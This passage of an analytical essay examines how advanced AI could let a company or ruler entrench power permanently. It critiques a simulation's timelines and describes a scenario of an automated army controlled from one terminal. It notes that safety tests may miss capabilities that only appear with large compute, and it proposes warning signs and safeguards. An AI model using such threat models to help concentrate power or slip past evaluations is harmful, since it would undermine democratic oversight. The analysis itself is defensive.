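The strength of the reaction is the strength of the laws multiplied by the fraction that lobbying leaves intact, so a full-strength law that lobbyists weaken by 92% produces a reaction of 8%. In every scenario, the reaction is below 8% by the time the companies hold 60% of power, the simulation's threshold for a crisis. The post also says that the reaction can become negative, but under its formula that would require lobbying to remove more than the whole law.

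The companies reach 60% in 2031, 2038 or 2041, depending on how quickly AI replaces workers. The two delays total four years, so the deadline for intervening is 2027 in the fastest scenario and would be 2034 in the middle one. The 2027 date therefore seems to depend mainly on using the fastest scenario and on the assumed delays. The author admits that the 60% threshold is a choice and that the dates could be wrong by three to five years. If 2027 is off by five years, the time to intervene might have run out in 2022 or might last until 2032.

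The author thinks the most important parameter is how much a lead in AI research compounds. Nobody outside the companies has measured this, and the public gaps between developers, measured in months, have been fairly steady. The lobbying assumption is also doubtful because it uses recent growth rates, including a sevenfold rise in OpenAI's lobbying spending in one year. Five more years at that rate would multiply the spending by almost 17,000.

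Events in 2026 fit some parts of the simulation better than others. Its bleakest assumption is that people notice the danger only when they lose their jobs, which also takes away their leverage. But AI became a prominent election issue that year while most people were still employed. Candidates campaigned on electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as well as job losses, and the AI industry's spending did not stop the reaction.

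The assumed delay before laws take effect is more realistic, but may be too short, since Europe's AI law took longer. If voters are alert but laws arrive late, the author's most useful proposal is a regulator with standing powers, which could act without waiting for new legislation. The author thinks this could cut the political delay to less than 18 months.

The post puts the chance of a stable autocracy, or something equivalent, at 55–65% within 20 years. It defines this as ten or fewer entities controlling over 60% of the world's economic power in a way that democracies could not reverse. According to 80,000 Hours, no company today earns as much as 1% of world output. Ten companies would need to average more than 6% each to meet the definition. That is possible if AI transforms the economy, but the simulation doesn't provide enough support for a forecast that it will probably happen.

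### Why the point of no return could pass unnoticed

Power could become permanently entrenched without a coup or any obvious end to democracy; elections might continue but no longer matter. In an interview, Rose Hadshar of Forethought doubts that checks and balances, which developed over centuries at human speed, will work against vast numbers of fast AI workers.

A scenario from Forethought shows how ordinary the decisive step could look. An army has replaced all its soldiers with machines, but thousands of officers each command a small part of it. Someone with full legal authority then orders an AI system to bring all the controls together in a single terminal. Whoever holds the terminal, including a thief, can now direct the whole army alone. Citizens are as free the next day as they were before. Nobody has broken the law or planned a coup, so monitoring for illegal orders would not have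 detected the change.

Safety tests might not reveal how powerful a holder has become. James Tillman, also writing for Forethought, argues that some recent models keep improving when given far more computing power for a task than they used on any one task in training. A model that seems harmless in a cheap test might be dangerous if its owner can spend a thousand times as much on the same problem. Tillman thinks developers began to master this kind of scaling only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

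History may also give false reassurance, because centuries of upheaval would look much the same whether or not upheaval was about to stop. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot.

The point of no return can also come before anyone has the technology for permanent control, because a ruler may need only to stay in office until it arrives. How likely this is depends on the ruler's yearly risk of losing power and the length of the wait:

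| Yearly risk of losing power | Still in power after 10 years | Still in power after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 64% |
| 10% | 35% | 81% |
| 3% | 74% | 94% |

A ruler with a 20% risk of losing power each year is insecure by historical standards. Such a ruler would probably fall before the technology arrived if it were ten years away, but would probably survive to use it if it were two years away. An elected leader early in a four-year term could wait two years without having to win another election. Faster AI progress could therefore leave a ruler permanently entrenched even if the ruler did nothing in the meantime to become more secure.

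The time before permanent entrenchment becomes possible may be getting shorter. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. It is unknown how much of this speed would carry over to the technology of political control, since machines that could replace an army need factories as well as software.

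### Signs that an escape route is closing

Warning signs are most useful if people can see them before a crisis. For each way entrenched power has ended, the table gives one sign that permanent entrenchment is approaching and one that it is receding.

| Escape route | Sign that it is closing | Sign that it remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat from abroad | The leading country's AI becomes many times as capable as its rivals', and the ratio rises with each generation | Rivals match the leader's new models within months, and their nuclear deterrents still work |
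| Defection | One person can direct a decisive part of the army without any officer passing on the order | Soldiers or officials refuse an illegal order, and the order fails |
| Popular resistance | The state and economy keep running through a general strike | A strike forces the government to change course |
| Succession | A ruler can name a successor without a vote, or arranges for AI to carry on the ruler's policies | A new leader takes office and reverses the old one's policies |
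| New technology | The leading company's own AI makes almost every important advance, and the methods stay secret | A newcomer overtakes the leader with a method the leader lacked |
| Law | A leader or company loses in court or at an election and ignores the result | An entrenched leader loses an election and leaves |

The evidence in 2026 was mixed. Viktor Orbán had governed Hungary since 2010 and rewritten its constitution and election law, yet he lost the April election. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out that would-be autocrats lose elections fairly often.

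Elsewhere, leaders have been closing the legal route and the succession route together. CIVICUS's *Autocracy by legal means* (2026) reports that parliament, not voters, will now choose Zimbabwe's president, and that in Cameroon an appointed vice-president could take over without an election. Because such changes go through courts and parliaments, they do not bring the international penalties that follow a coup. These leaders did not need advanced AI, so the cases provide little evidence about the loop, but they do show that a ruler can close a route while following the required procedure.

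The early closures are easy to underrate because each adds only a few years to a ruler's average time in power. Suppose each of the six routes independently has a 1% chance per year of ending a ruler's power. The ruler then lasts about 17 years on average. Closing one route raises this to 20 years, and closing a second raises it to 25. With only one route left, the average is 100 years, and closing that one makes the ruler permanent. Counting how often rulers fall would not reveal the first few closures, so people would have to check each route directly, for example by finding out how many officers must agree before an automated unit moves.

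### Expiry dates and other ways to keep reversal possible

Governments may need unusual powers during rapid AI progress, such as the power to take over data centres or stop a company's research. An expiry date ends these powers unless their supporters win a new vote to keep them, so opponents don't need to win a vote to remove them.

The March 1933 law that let Hitler legislate without parliament also had an expiry date, four years later, but by 1937 he controlled the parliament that renewed it. American national emergencies end after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. Term limits similarly put an end date on a leader's time in office, but Freedom House's *Overstaying Their Welcome* (2026) warns that heads of state are increasingly getting around them.

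An expiry date on power works better if someone the holder doesn't control decides whether to renew it, and if the holder loses something essential when it lapses. From 1689 the English Parliament usually gave the crown the legal power to discipline its army for only a year at a time. A king who stopped calling Parliament would soon have had an army he could not lawfully discipline. A modern legislature might do the same with computing power or the codes for automated weapons, which would stop working unless it renewed them. This lock would not bind a ruler whose engineers could remove it, so it would have to be in place before the ruler controlled the engineers.

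Countries can also choose whether a global agreement is permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995, they extended it indefinitely. MacAskill notes that a treaty enforced by AI could have an expiry date, which would let countries prevent damaging conflicts without binding people a thousand years later. Countries would need to make sure that the AI also stopped enforcing the treaty on that date.

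Slowing AI research would delay the point at which permanent control becomes possible. Amodei and other company leaders have called for this, usually calling it "pacing". Parrack argues in Forethought's newsletter that the United States can risk capping the computing power its companies spend on research, while letting people keep using existing AI, because its advantage over China lies mainly in its chips. But rahulxyz doubts the companies' sincerity because they released more capable models after calling for a slower pace. A slowdown that bound only some developers could also help whoever ignored it.

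Armies could borrow from the control of nuclear weapons, where a few people also command overwhelming force. Researchers at Forethought recommend, among other safeguards, using cryptography to make sure that automated forces act only on genuine orders. This would stop a hacker or a thief, but not a president who gave a genuine order to seize parliament, so keeping command divided among many officers also matters.

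The main objection to making everything temporary is that some protections need to last. If a ban on armies loyal to one person expired after ten years, anyone who wanted such an army would know when they could raise one. The limits in the last treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons ended when the treaty expired in February 2026. Expiry dates make good rules easier to remove as well as bad ones, and a society with no permanent rules might end up in a lock-in that a permanent rule would have prevented.

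One answer is to make permanent only those rules that keep later change possible. West Germans did this in their 1949 constitution, after seeing how Hitler had used the law. No majority, however large, may remove its protections for human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, but voters can change almost everything else. A permanent rule that no one person may command a whole army would similarly leave future voters free to choose their own policies, whereas a permanent state religion would not. Even a narrow rule carries some risk, because a government could call its opponents a threat to democracy and use the rule to ban them. Independent courts would have to decide whether the accusation was true.
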